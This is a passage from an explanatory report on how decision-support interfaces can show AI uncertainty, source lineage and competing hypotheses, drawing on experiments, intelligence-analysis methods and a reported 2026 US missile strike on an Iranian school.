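In the first case, the red light may have steered people away from the right reply. In the second, two yellow lights left the choice open, while the numbers still showed the wrong reply ahead. Moving the boundary between yellow and red could have reversed either effect, and the designer sets that boundary before knowing which cases will fall near it. The groups also differed on an email where the AI was right, which the researchers could not explain, so some of these differences may come from the emails.

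### Details on request

An interface can keep the screen uncluttered by showing details only when the operator asks for them, but operators may not ask. Users of the military map described earlier understood the situation less well when they had to point at a target to see its probability.

A chatbot takes this approach to an extreme by showing almost everything in response to a question. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) compared a chatbot with a dashboard, a screen of charts and tables. The 134 participants made industrial decisions for a living. The chatbot reduced their rated workload overall and helped them finish the easier tasks faster, but both advantages shrank as the tasks became more complex. Neither interface produced consistently better decisions.

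Figliè and colleagues recommend combining a chatbot for finding information with a permanent display of evidence that people can inspect. For uncertainty, this suggests that the screen should always show any doubt that could reverse the decision, because operators cannot ask about a doubt if the interface gives no sign of it. The calculation behind a figure such as "70%" can be one click away, since operators who see the figure can ask how the software arrived at it.

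### Different detail for the analyst and the decision-maker

An intelligence analyst may spend a day on a question that a minister considers for five minutes. In *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024) studied how analysts should tell senior officials how uncertain AI-based findings are. The Alan Turing Institute carried out the study for Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation and its signals intelligence agency, GCHQ. The researchers interviewed 30 analysts and other officials, and ran an exercise in which 16 senior officials responded to invented AI findings about election security.

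The officials differed widely in what they could use. A minority asked how the models worked and how well they had performed. Those with technical knowledge led the discussion, which left others out of parts of it. One participant said "I know so little about AI" and did not feel confident enough to decide. Hughes and colleagues therefore recommend giving everyone an assessment that a non-specialist can understand, and making technical detail available in an annex or from an expert in the room for those who want it.

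They also propose condensing the uncertainty into a single confidence rating. The analyst first reduces many measures, such as error rates and the origin of the training data, to the model's accuracy and its consistency over time, then combines these two into the rating. The rating helps determine which standard terms for probability and confidence to use in the final assessment.

A summary rating such as "medium" saves a minister a lot of reading, but like any summary it leaves out detail. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time on average but does badly in some months, and another is right a steady 80% of the time. Both might be rated "medium". A minister using the first model should ask whether this is one of its bad months, but the rating gives no reason to.

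Hughes and colleagues would not always tell decision-makers that AI was used. They argue that if it played only a minor part, disclosure could overload the reader or give the tool's findings too much weight. The false report about the Chinese ship, which officials at first took for ordinary intelligence, shows the risk of misjudging when to disclose. A reasonable minimum is to disclose the use of AI whenever the conclusion depends on its output being correct.

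Analysts need more detail than ministers do. But according to the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, it is still unclear how analysts engage with uncertainty information from the large models behind current AI tools.

### Asking for the person's judgement first

An interface can also hold back the tool's answer until the operator has recorded their own. Buçinca and colleagues tested this in 2021, along with other designs that force people to think before they accept a suggestion. Spillner and colleagues report that these designs reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did, but that people liked them less. Markus and colleagues add that they demanded more mental effort. The operator's extra work is thus thinking rather than reading, which may be worthwhile where an error would have serious consequences.

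Other experiments also found that the order matters. Spillner and colleagues cite one by Fogliato and colleagues, in which people who made their own judgment first were less likely to agree with an AI, and one by Green and Chen, in which judging first improved the joint performance of people and software. Showing marks on medical images only after a first search seems to help for the same reason.

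The drawback is that people can become attached to their first answer. In the experiment on university students, the longer participants had spent on their own choice, the less likely they were to abandon it. When their first choice was wrong and the AI was right, they kept their choice about half the time. Measuring only how often people accepted wrong advice would miss this under-reliance.

Judging a case before seeing the tool's answer also takes time that operators may not have. If an unaided judgement takes four minutes and reviewing the tool's answer takes one, an operator can handle 12 cases an hour with both steps and 60 with the review alone. A hospital could ask for a first judgement on every biopsy, but this would be impractical for every message in an email program. An organisation could instead require first judgements for the highest-stakes decisions and a random sample of the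 rest, which would also show how often the tool changes people's minds.

### Testing software that chooses which doubts to show

Most of these methods require someone to decide which doubts an operator sees. If software makes that choice, it influences the outcome even though it recommends nothing. For example, a tool that marks 20 of 1,000 reports as doubtful in effect signals that the operator can leave the other 980 alone.

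Cambridge Judge Business School's *Why human expertise still matters in the age of AI certainty* describes a study of experts who presented computer-generated pictures of the future to laypeople. The level of detail affected how certain the forecast seemed and how much the experts' judgement counted. When experts showed the pictures directly, the future looked so certain that laypeople no longer saw a need for expert guidance. Experts kept their role when they chose what to show and preserved a suitable amount of uncertainty.

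An organisation can measure this influence by planting known errors, a method called error seeding. It should plant some in outputs that the software marks as doubtful and some in outputs that it leaves unmarked. A second group of operators should review the same outputs with every confidence score visible. Suppose that the test gives these results:

| Display | Errors caught in marked outputs | Errors caught in unmarked outputs |
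|---|---|---|
| Software selects the doubts | 16 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Every score visible | 13 of 20 | 9 of 20 |

Selection helps with the errors that the software suspects and harms the search for the others. Which display is better depends on s, the share of real errors that the software marks. Selection catches more errors overall if

0.80s + 0.20(1 − s) > 0.65s + 0.45(1 − s)

which is true when s is above 62.5%. If the software marks 80% of real errors, operators catch 68% of them with selection and 61% with every score visible. If it marks only half, they catch 50% and 55%. A real test would need far more than 20 errors of each kind, because chance could easily produce differences of this size.

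Seeding can also help estimate how many real errors operators miss. If operators catch 60% of the planted errors and find 12 real ones in the same batch, the batch probably contained about 12 / 0.6 = 20 real errors, of which eight went unnoticed. This works only if the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones. Workers in the emissions experiment caught misspelled numbers far more often than accounting errors, so an organisation that planted only misspelled numbers would greatly overestimate how many real errors its operators catch.

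Airport security already uses such tests during live work. Software inserts fake images of weapons into X-ray pictures of real bags, then tells the screeners whether they noticed. This is safe because the software reveals the fake before anyone acts on it. A hospital or a military headquarters would need the same safeguard. Regular tests may also keep operators more alert, since they know the next output could contain a planted error. The results may therefore overstate how well operators perform during periods without tests.

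## Source lineage: showing where a conclusion came from

A confidence score doesn't show what data the software learned from. Military Times describes an experimental targeting program that the US Air Force tested in 2021. The program was right about 25% of the time in real conditions but reported 90% confidence, and the general in charge attributed the failure to training on the wrong data. Source lineage, also called provenance, is the record of which sources, dates and processing steps produced a statement. It lets an operator judge the evidence separately from the software's confidence in it.

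### What a lineage record holds

A full lineage record lists each original source, its date, and the person or sensor that collected it. It then lists every later step, such as translating, merging or summarising, along with who or what did it and what changed.

In 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published a general model for such records called PROV. An entity in this model is a thing, such as a photograph or a sentence. An activity uses or produces entities, and an agent is the person, organisation or program responsible. Named relations connect them, as in this record for the earlier bridge summary:

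| PROV relation | Entry |
|---|---|
| used | The summarising run read the photograph, the informant's report and the patrol's report |
| wasGeneratedBy | The run produced the line "Northern bridge intact, passable for lorries" |
| wasDerivedFrom | The line comes from the photograph and the informant's report |
| wasAssociatedWith | A language model carried out the run |
| actedOnBehalfOf | The model worked for the duty analyst |

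The first and third rows together show that the software read the patrol's report but left it out, which nobody could tell from the summary. The fourth row would have warned the officials who mistook the false report about the Chinese ship for ordinary intelligence. But the entries have to be true. A program can reliably log which files it opened, but a language model's own account of which files shaped a sentence may be wrong.

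PROV records where a statement came from but not how good the source was. The 2015 version of Intelligence Community Directive 206, a rule for US intelligence agencies, covers both. Analysts should cite their sources, describe what affects each source's quality, and sum up the strengths and weaknesses of the evidence as a whole. The description can cover the age of the information, the source's access to it and any likely bias. For the bridge, it would add that the informant has a poor record and only heard about the lorries secondhand. If The Cipher Brief is right, finished reports often fall short of this rule.

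An interface can attach a short version to each statement and keep the originals one click away:

> Bridge standing nine days ago.
> *1 aerial photograph · 9 days old · nothing newer*

A list of twelve sources at the end of a summary is much less useful, because the reader has to work out which one is about the bridge.

### Three reports, one informant

A commander receives three reports that the enemy has mined the northern bridge. One is an informant's message, one is an article in a local newspaper, and one comes from an allied agency. The commander had put the chance of mines at 10%, which is odds of 1 to 9. A genuine report is three times likelier if the bridge is mined than if it isn't, so each independent report triples the odds:

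odds after = (1 / 9) × 3ᵏ

where k is the number of independent reports.

| Independent reports | Odds | Chance that the bridge is mined |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 to 9 | 25% |
| 2 | 9 to 9 | 50% |
| 3 | 27 to 9 | 75% |

Now suppose the newspaper got its story from the same informant, and the allied agency took its report from the newspaper. The commander then has only one independent report, so the right figure is 25%. A commander who counts three will use 75% and probably send the lorries another way. Only the lineage distinguishes this situation from the previous one. The wording of the reports may not reveal the shared source, because a journalist and an intelligence officer write differently even when they repeat the same rumour.

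Repetition can add a little evidence. If the newspaper and the agency each did some checking, so that each was 1.2 times as likely to repeat a true claim as a false one, the odds would be 3 × 1.2 × 1.2 = 4.32 to 9, or about 32%, which is still much nearer to 25% than to 75%.

Intelligence officers use the term "circular reporting" when a claim comes back to them through another channel and seems to confirm itself. A single source can also produce many reports without circular reporting. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US military intelligence distributed almost a hundred reports from one defector, known as Curveball, about mobile biological weapons laboratories. He later admitted inventing the story.

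A language model that reads such a file may well write "numerous reports indicate". Software with a lineage record can instead trace the wasDerivedFrom links to their origins and display "3 reports, 1 origin". If the newspaper won't name its source, the accurate display is "3 reports, 1 to 3 origins", which puts the chance between 25% and 75% and gives the commander a reason to find out more. Agencies that have to protect an informant's identity can use a code number, since the reader only needs to know that two reports share a source.

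Reviews can also rely on the same source. If five officers each approve a target after reading the same database entry, their approvals are not five independent confirmations of that entry.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation, reports more than 150 deaths, including at least 123 children. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* cites Iranian state media's count of at least 168 children and 14 teachers, and Amnesty International's count of 156 people, including 120 children. Military Times cites UN and Iranian officials who put the total at no fewer than 168 deaths.

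The US target database listed the site as a facility of the Revolutionary Guard, the elite wing of Iran's military. It had once been part of a naval compound. The two reports already named and the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), also by Bloomberg, give this sequence:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2013 | Satellite images show the school and the base in one compound |
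| 2016 | Images show a fence between them and a separate school entrance |
| 2018 | An image shows painted walls, a football pitch and play markings |
| 2019 | An analyst notes changes at the site in a tool with no link to the target database |
| Later years | Reviewers look at the building several more times, but nobody updates the database |
| February 2026 | Staff enter the site into the Maven Smart System with its old classification, and it becomes a recommended target for the first day |

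So the US intelligence system already held the information that could have saved the school. In PROV's terms, the analyst's note was an entity with no relation linking it to the target record, so nobody who opened the record could find it. The database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and often relies on people typing in updates. A more automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. Congress's auditors said in 2020 that MIDB could not meet current needs, but it is still the authoritative source under the Pentagon's April 2026 targeting doctrine.

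Reports differ on how old the information was. The New York Times reported that targeting staff used imagery that was seven years out of date. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) cites a CNN report that much of the intelligence behind the first targets, including data on the base beside the school, was more than ten years old. If the seven-year figure is right, the images were from about 2019, when the fence and playground were already visible from space. The date someone last checked what the site was would then matter more than the date of the images. A lineage record should include both dates, because a new image doesn't help if nobody has reconsidered the site's label.

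Intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders, among others, normally examine a target before a strike. The New Indian Express, summarising Bloomberg's findings, says confidence in the military classification stayed high at every stage. One would expect this if each stage worked from the same entry. A civilian-harm team might have brought in separate information, but the Pentagon had cut the team at US Central Command (Centcom) from ten people to one, and the team did not review the site. The officials who described the inquiry could not say whether such a review would have raised doubts.

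CNN reported that the Pentagon's platform for developing targets also carried alerts that some records needed re-verifying, and that commanders who wanted to move quickly set them aside. If much of the target data was over ten years old, these alerts may have appeared on a large share of the list and so would not have made the school stand out. Clearing them all would have been slow. When the US began updating several thousand old target records for North Korea in 2017, the work took more than a year. The analyst's note about a new fence and a separate entrance would have been a much more specific warning than an alert that the record was old, but the note was in the other tool.

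### The dispute over AI's part

Albergotti (March 2026) reported in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign blamed the people who compile target lists and study satellite photographs. The site was a fixed target that had probably been on a list for years, and an internet search could have turned up the school.

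Officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry later told Bloomberg about a series of small failures, including too much reliance on Maven. Some Centcom staff expected the software to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, though it isn't clear why. Maven had also cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes, in a campaign that hit more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours. Palantir, which makes Maven, told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

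These accounts mostly concern different parts of the process and can all be true. People left a wrong entry in the database, the software processed it quickly, and reviewers missed it. Some reviewers thought the software was checking the entry, and they would have made an omission error, as Skitka's students did. None of the reports shows that an AI system chose the school by itself. The September sources took part in the inquiry, so they were better placed to know what happened than the March sources, but they too are anonymous. It is still unclear why some staff were waiting for Maven to flag old data if another platform was already doing so.

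The US had not publicly accepted responsibility when Bloomberg's investigation appeared in September. That month, UN investigators found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime and said the US had not done everything feasible to verify the target. In October, Pentagon officials planned to withhold their own report until at least after the midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

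### What changed in the targeting checks

The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that Centcom has since tightened its procedures and given AI a larger part in checking intelligence. The Russian news site 72news.ru gives more detail, citing Bloomberg's September coverage through the agency RIA Novosti. Its article *Военные США изменили работу ИИ после удара по школе в Иране* says that the command added new open data on where civilians are and made dozens of adjustments to Maven, and that AI now draws on additional data to determine a building's use. Palantir also gave Maven functions that recheck the intelligence behind a target and look for anything that would disqualify it. One person familiar with this work told Bloomberg that it had already caught some anomalies.

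These checks address the right weakness, since the school plainly appeared in public sources, including its own website. But nobody has published how many wrong entries the new functions miss. Staff who once assumed without good reason that Maven would catch stale data now have some reason to expect it, so they may look less carefully themselves. Some defence officials and experts privately warned Bloomberg that a repeat remains likely.

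### Whether people open the sources

Lineage can't affect a decision if the operator never looks at it, and members of the public seldom follow links once they have an answer. The Pew Research Center analysed the web browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When a Google results page included an AI summary, they clicked a link inside the summary on 1% of visits. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of visits with a summary and 15% of visits without one. Google shows summaries more often for some kinds of questions, which may explain part of that gap.

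In a 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues, 308 people answered factual questions with a language model's help. Explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, whether these were right or wrong. Explanations that contradicted themselves reduced reliance on wrong answers, and so did listing sources. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) point out in *Show me the evidence* that people opened a source only 22% to 28% of the time, and suggest that the listed sites' good reputation may explain the benefit better than their contents. But a good reputation should make a wrong answer more convincing, so the minority who clicked may account for much of the improvement.

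Their own experiment removed most of the effort of clicking through to the evidence. It gave 208 people eight claims to fact-check, each with an AI verdict and two evidence documents that opened from boxes on the same screen. Half of the verdicts were wrong. For every claim, 64% of people opened both documents, and only three people never opened any. Participants accepted 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones. Everyone had access to the evidence, so the experiment can't show how much that access improved their judgement. Participants also had up to five minutes per claim and nothing else to do, and few analysts work under those conditions.

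Written explanations led people to read less of the evidence. Of the people who saw only a verdict and a certainty score, 83% opened all the evidence, compared with 55% to 57% of those who also saw an explanation. In the experiment with medical questions, people also clicked links less when they saw the step-by-step uncertainty display.

The researchers deliberately left out who wrote the documents, and participants wanted this information. Many tried to guess it from the format, the language and above all the use of statistics. Some found a document more credible because it contained numbers, even though they didn't know where the numbers came from. People who can't see a document's source may therefore rely on such unreliable cues.

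Outside the laboratory, chatbots often give users no link to a source. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) examined 489,283 exchanges from two public collections of conversations. Of the answers that made a checkable claim or recommendation, 31.9% appealed to research, experts or some other authority, while 1.33% contained a web address, a ratio of about 24 to 1. The software that detected these appeals also counted some phrases that weren't appeals, and correcting for this lowers the ratio to about 16 to 1. Some links that users saw may also be missing from the saved conversations.

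Users asked for support or disputed the answer in 28.7% of these exchanges. In the rest, they carried on without visibly checking, though some may have checked elsewhere. The rate varied widely between users, so the average is a poor estimate for any one of them. Among conversations with at least five such exchanges, the most sceptical tenth of users questioned at least about 70% of answers.

### A citation that exists and one that supports the claim

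Citations can increase people's trust in an answer without supporting it. In a 2025 experiment by Ding and colleagues, people asked a chatbot questions and received answers with zero, one or five citations, some relevant and others random. People trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random. Those who checked the citations trusted the answers less. This doesn't contradict the finding by Kim and colleagues, who had made sure that their sources contained correct information, which can help people catch errors.

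Some citations refer to sources that don't exist. In the American court case *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers submitted precedents that an AI system had invented, and the judge penalised them. A working link rules out this problem but not a subtler one, where the document exists but doesn't say what the answer claims.

Researchers measure the subtler failure in two ways. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to. Citation recall is the share of statements fully supported by their citations, so a statement with no citation lowers recall. In 2023, Liu, Zhang and Liang tested four AI search engines and found a precision of 74.5% and a recall of 51.5%. In 2025, Wu and colleagues found that about 30% of the statements in GPT-4o's answers to medical questions lacked support from the sources it cited, even though it could search the web. The same year,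 journalists working with the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC judged more than 3,000 answers about the news from four AI assistants and found that 31% had serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions.

These figures all come from models older than the best ones of late 2026, and they measure different things, so they don't show a trend. Even if models improved a lot, readers would still have to check citations. If 95% of statements have a citation that supports them, a summary with 20 statements contains one unsupported statement on average. The chance that all 20 have support is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, if the errors are independent.

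An accurate citation can also lead to a disaster if the source is wrong. If a tool had written that the site in Minab was a Revolutionary Guard facility and cited the target database, the citation would have existed and supported the claim, but the database was wrong.

### Cues that work without a click

Since many people won't open a source, the interface should show the most important parts of its lineage beside the statement. Age and the number of independent origins are good candidates because both fit in a few words and either can change how much weight a claim deserves. A bare citation mark is a poor candidate because it looks the same whether the source is good or useless. None of the experiments above tested an age label or a count of origins on its own. The case for them rests on the arithmetic, the low rates of clicking, and the military map study, which favoured permanent labels.

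The convoy experiment with the fog reports suggested that a record's age needs some interpretation to be useful. How much age matters depends on how fast the thing the record describes changes. If 1% of military sites pass into civilian use each year, a ten-year-old record has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰ chance of being wrong for that reason, which is nearly 10%. "About 1 in 10 records this old is wrong" is more informative to a commander than "last updated 2016", provided that someone has estimated the rate from past cases.

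Contrary evidence should be visible too, even if nobody has resolved it. For the school, the line under the target's name could have read:

> *Military facility · 1 database entry · images 7 years old · analyst noted changes in 2019*

Software could have produced this line only if the two systems had been connected. A commander in a hurry might still have disregarded it, as commanders reportedly did with the alerts. For decisions that could kill people, the software can therefore hold back any target with an old record or an unresolved note until someone has examined a new image. This would delay some legitimate strikes, but it would give reviewers more to look at than the original entry.

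## Alternative hypotheses: showing what else the evidence could mean

A reviewer who reads a line such as "analyst noted changes in 2019" can tell that something may not fit, but not what else could be true. The target record for the school in Minab gave one description, a military facility, which reviewers could accept or question. If the screen had also shown "school in a former naval compound", the fence, the separate entrance and the football pitch would all have favoured that description.

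Alternative hypotheses are other explanations of the same evidence. A single recommendation hides them and reduces an open question to yes or no. The earlier photograph of lorries queuing at the northern bridge, for example, fits a checkpoint as well as a broken roadway. If a tool displays only "Roadway broken: take another route", with buttons to accept or reject it, the commander sees no mention of a checkpoint and has no reason to reject the recommendation based on the queue. If the display lists both explanations, the commander can ask which fits better and what further fact would tell them apart.

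### The evidence matrix

The best-known method for comparing explanations, which requires only pencil and paper, comes from *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999), a book that grew out of articles for CIA analysts. Heuer argued that analysts tend to pick the answer they suspect is right and then look for evidence that supports it. They usually find some, but most of it fits other answers equally well.

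Heuer's remedy, *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* (ACH), has eight steps:

1. List every reasonable explanation, preferably with colleagues who see the problem differently. Drop an explanation only if there is evidence against it, since a lack of evidence for it proves little.
2. List the evidence and arguments, including assumptions and anything that ought to be visible but isn't.
3. Draw a matrix with the explanations across the top and the evidence down the side. Take one item at a time and judge how well it fits each explanation.
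4. Reword or add explanations where necessary, and move any item that doesn't help to separate them to another list.
5. Work down each column and try to disprove that explanation. The likeliest one is usually the one with the least evidence against it.
6. Ask how the conclusion would change if the few decisive items were wrong, or if an opponent had planted them.
7. Report how likely each explanation is, including the ones that lost.
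8. Name future events that would change the conclusion, such as lorries starting to cross the bridge.

The third step is the most important. Heuer calls a piece of evidence diagnostic if it helps tell the explanations apart. A high temperature is good evidence that a patient is ill, but it doesn't help much in deciding which illness the patient has.

Analysts usually fill the cells with pluses and minuses, but Heuer also allows probabilities. Each number is then the chance of seeing the item if the explanation at the top of the column is true. Suppose that the photograph of the bridge also shows a crane:

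| Evidence | If the roadway is broken | If there is a checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Lorries are queuing on the near bank | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| A crane is parked beside the bridge | 0.6 | 0.2 |

If the two explanations were equally likely beforehand, and the items are independent under each explanation, the odds that the roadway is broken are

odds = (1 / 1) × (0.8 / 0.8) × (0.6 / 0.2) = 3 to 1

or 75%. The queue has no effect on the answer. A list headed "Evidence that the roadway is broken" would nevertheless show two items in favour, and a commander who gave the queue as much weight as the crane would arrive at odds of 9 to 1, or 90%.

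Missing evidence also needs to be checked against each hypothesis. Before India tested nuclear weapons in 1998, US intelligence had reported no sign that it would do so soon. Heuer argues that analysts using ACH would have listed the possibility that India was preparing a test and hiding the preparations. They would then have had to ask whether they could expect to see any sign of well-hidden preparations. If not, the lack of signs was nearly as likely with a test coming as without one, and gave them little reason to rule out a test. Heuer made this argument in hindsight, so it illustrates the method but doesn't show that it works.

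### What happened when analysts used it

US and British government handbooks recommend ACH, but few good studies have tested it. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, randomly assigned 50 British analysts either to learn and use the method or to work in their own way. The analysts had to decide which of four tribes a captured man belonged to, using 12 facts such as the language he spoke. They knew each tribe's share of the population and how common each characteristic was in it, so the researchers could calculate the right answer. The most likely tribe had a probability of 46%, and the next had 31%.

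| | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the likeliest tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Considered how well each item separated the tribes | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Tested how far the conclusion depended on their assumptions | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Ranked some tribes as equally likely | 20 of 25 | 3 of 16 |

ACH taught analysts some good habits but did not measurably improve their answers. One likely reason is that it gives no guidance on how common each explanation is before the evidence is considered. If checkpoints are nine times as common as broken roadways, the odds of a broken roadway are 1 to 9 before anyone sees the crane and 3 to 9 afterwards. The chance of a broken roadway is then 25%, compared with 75% if the two were equally common, although the matrix is the same in both cases. *Applying Epistemology to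 Intelligence Analysis* (2025), an article in the CIA's journal, objects more broadly that Heuer's approach attributes analysts' mistakes to psychology and neglects errors of logic.

The tied rankings show how comparing explanations can create a false balance. Under ACH, the analysts had to reduce precise percentages to a five-point scale, which can give a strong clue and a weak one the same mark. Explanations that differ in probability may then get equal scores.

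The trial was small enough to miss a moderate benefit. Of the 25 untrained analysts, 14 drew much the same matrix without being told to, and only five of the trained analysts followed the rule of counting just the evidence against each tribe. Dhami and colleagues expect ACH to do no better on real problems, which are messier. That is plausible for weighing evidence, but the researchers supplied all four hypotheses, so the trial could not show whether ACH helps people think of explanations they would otherwise miss, which may be its main value.

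Other tests, mostly of confirmation bias (the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes), have also been discouraging. In a 2008 experiment with 24 people, Lehner and colleagues found that ACH reduced this bias among people with no experience of analysis but not among those with experience, who had less of it to begin with. Whitesmith found in 2019 that ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor the influence of the order in which evidence arrives, according to *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*.

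The layout of the matrix may be part of the problem. Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, gave 161 students and staff at a British university the same kind of evidence in different layouts. People were less likely to show confirmation bias when each hypothesis had its own row, but Heuer's layout, with hypotheses in columns, did not help. Reading along a row may make it easier to consider one explanation at a time. The paper also describes a trial with 191 law students in which ACH made no difference to how likely they thought a suspect was to be guilty. Only about a third of those trained in it reported using the matrix.

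Software can do some of the work that people find hard. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* analysed the probabilities that the 50 British analysts gave for the four tribes. Adjusting each analyst's figures to total 100% and then averaging them across analysts reduced the average error by 61%.

### The Navy's display of evidence for and against

The US Navy had already tried displaying rival explanations in its programme on Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). The programme followed two opposite mistakes. In 1987 the captain of the USS Stark did not engage an approaching aircraft, which then attacked the ship, and in 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down an airliner.

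Much of the evidence fits more than one explanation. Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly explain in *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* (1996) that officers generally don't regard an aircraft above 20,000 feet as a threat and are more suspicious of one below 10,000 feet, but many aircraft fly in between. A low aircraft that slows down may be preparing to aim or may be slowing for a harmless reason. In early tests, some officers kept their first assessment of an aircraft whatever they learned later.

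The programme's answer was a panel called "Basis for Assessment", which Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison describe in *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*. An officer could select "threat" or "non-threat" and see the evidence for that assessment, the evidence against it, and the assumptions needed to accept it. The list of assumptions is especially useful because it can suggest what to check. For example, an officer may have to assume that an aircraft is armed in order to call it a threat, and a friendly aircraft nearby could go and look.

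*Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) reports a test of an early version of the whole display with eight teams of experienced officers. Each team worked through two simulated missions with the display and two without it. With the display, teams identified more of the critical aircraft and ships early and midway through a mission, though not near the end. They were also more likely to defend themselves in time against imminent threats, and they exchanged fewer messages to clarify the situation.

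These results don't show that the list of evidence helped, because it was one of several panels and the researchers could not measure each panel's effect separately. Officers spent more time on the panels for quick decisions, such as a graph of an aircraft's movements. They rated "Basis for Assessment" as a substantial help when the data conflicted and they had time to read it. This fits an earlier analysis of how such officers work. When they exchanged information about a situation, 87% of the exchanges involved matching it to a familiar pattern and 12% involved building an explanation. A display of rival explanations may therefore be more useful in unusual cases than in routine ones.

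### Evidence without a recommendation

The designers of the Navy's panel decided in advance which conclusions an officer could consider. Tim Miller's *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) proposes giving the operator more choice. In what Miller calls evaluative AI, the operator picks a hypothesis and asks for the evidence for and against it. The software can rule out unlikely options or suggest new ones, but it need not recommend any.

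*What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) contrasts this with the usual approach, "recommend and defend", in which software gives an answer and explains why it is right. An evaluative tool might instead list melanoma and two other conditions for a suspicious patch of skin, with the signs for and against each. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a working tool of this kind for images of skin cancer.

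That tool calculates a weight of evidence for each sign. In its simplest form, this is the logarithm of the ratio between two cells of the matrix:

weight = log₂ (chance of the item if the hypothesis is true / chance of the item if it is false)

For the hypothesis "roadway broken", the queue has a weight of log₂ (0.8 / 0.8) = 0 and the crane log₂ (0.6 / 0.2) ≈ 1.6. Evidence against a hypothesis has a negative weight. A display that draws each weight as a bar would show no bar for the queue, so the queue would not look like support.

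The software still influences the answer through the options it leaves out. Suppose that the lorries might also be waiting for nightfall, and that this would make the queue and the crane as likely as a checkpoint would. If all three explanations start out equally likely, the chance of a broken roadway is

0.48 / (0.48 + 0.16 + 0.16) = 60%

where each number is the product of a column. With only two explanations on the screen it was 75%. Letting operators add their own hypotheses helps, but the software can weigh only those for which it has suitable data. An extra row labelled "something else" would at least remind people that the list may be incomplete.

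In *From Evidence to Decision* (2024), Le and colleagues compared Miller's approach with giving people a recommendation and with giving them an explanation but no recommendation. People who saw evidence for and against each hypothesis made more accurate decisions than people who saw recommendations. They relied less on the AI when it was wrong, but were slightly more likely to reject it when it was right. According to *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024), they took no longer to decide.

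A later experiment found no gain in accuracy and a large increase in the time taken. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words, some of them chosen to mislead. The AI was right 70% of the time. One group worked without the AI. The others saw either a recommendation alone, a recommendation with an explanation, a recommendation with alternative interpretations to explore, or evidence with no recommendation.

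The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy, so Benk and Miller also measured how much evidence people required before they decided that a theme was present. They used signal detection theory, which separates this threshold from the ability to tell the two kinds of case apart:

- ability: d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)
- threshold: c = −0.5 × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

H is the share of real themes a person accepts, F is the share of false themes they accept, and Z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. Someone who accepts 80% of real themes and 20% of false ones has a threshold of 0. Someone who accepts 90% and 34% has the same ability and almost the same accuracy, but a threshold of −0.44. In a criminal investigation, the second person would accuse many more innocent people.

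| What people saw | Threshold compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | −0.19 |
| Recommendation and explanation | −0.34 |
| Recommendation and alternative interpretations | −0.21 |
| Evidence without a recommendation | −0.09 (not significant) |

When people had both a recommendation and alternative hypotheses, the alternatives did not cancel the recommendation's effect. A designer who wants people to consider the alternatives may therefore need to show them first and the recommendation later. Some interfaces similarly ask for the person's own judgement before showing the tool's answer.

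The lower thresholds that Benk and Miller call a "hidden bias" are not necessarily worse. Participants were cautious to begin with, and where a miss does more harm than a false alarm, accepting more cases could be an improvement. The thresholds for a plain recommendation and for evidence alone differ by only 0.10, which is weak evidence of a real difference between those two designs. All the participants were laypeople, although those who knew more about such puzzles were no less affected.

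People took an average of 48.5 seconds per decision with evidence alone and 28.9 seconds with a plain recommendation, which works out to about 74 and 124 cases an hour. If the software could identify the most ambiguous fifth of cases and show evidence alone only for those, a person could handle about 110 an hour.

### Which rivals deserve a place on the screen

A poorly chosen alternative can make the leading explanation look stronger than it is. Suppose the display replaces the checkpoint with a village market, which would explain the queue just as well but would give only a 0.01 chance of a crane. If the two explanations start out equally likely, the chance of a broken roadway is now 0.48 / (0.48 + 0.008), or 98%, although the photograph is the same. A commander might be more confident than before because the tool appears to have checked an alternative.

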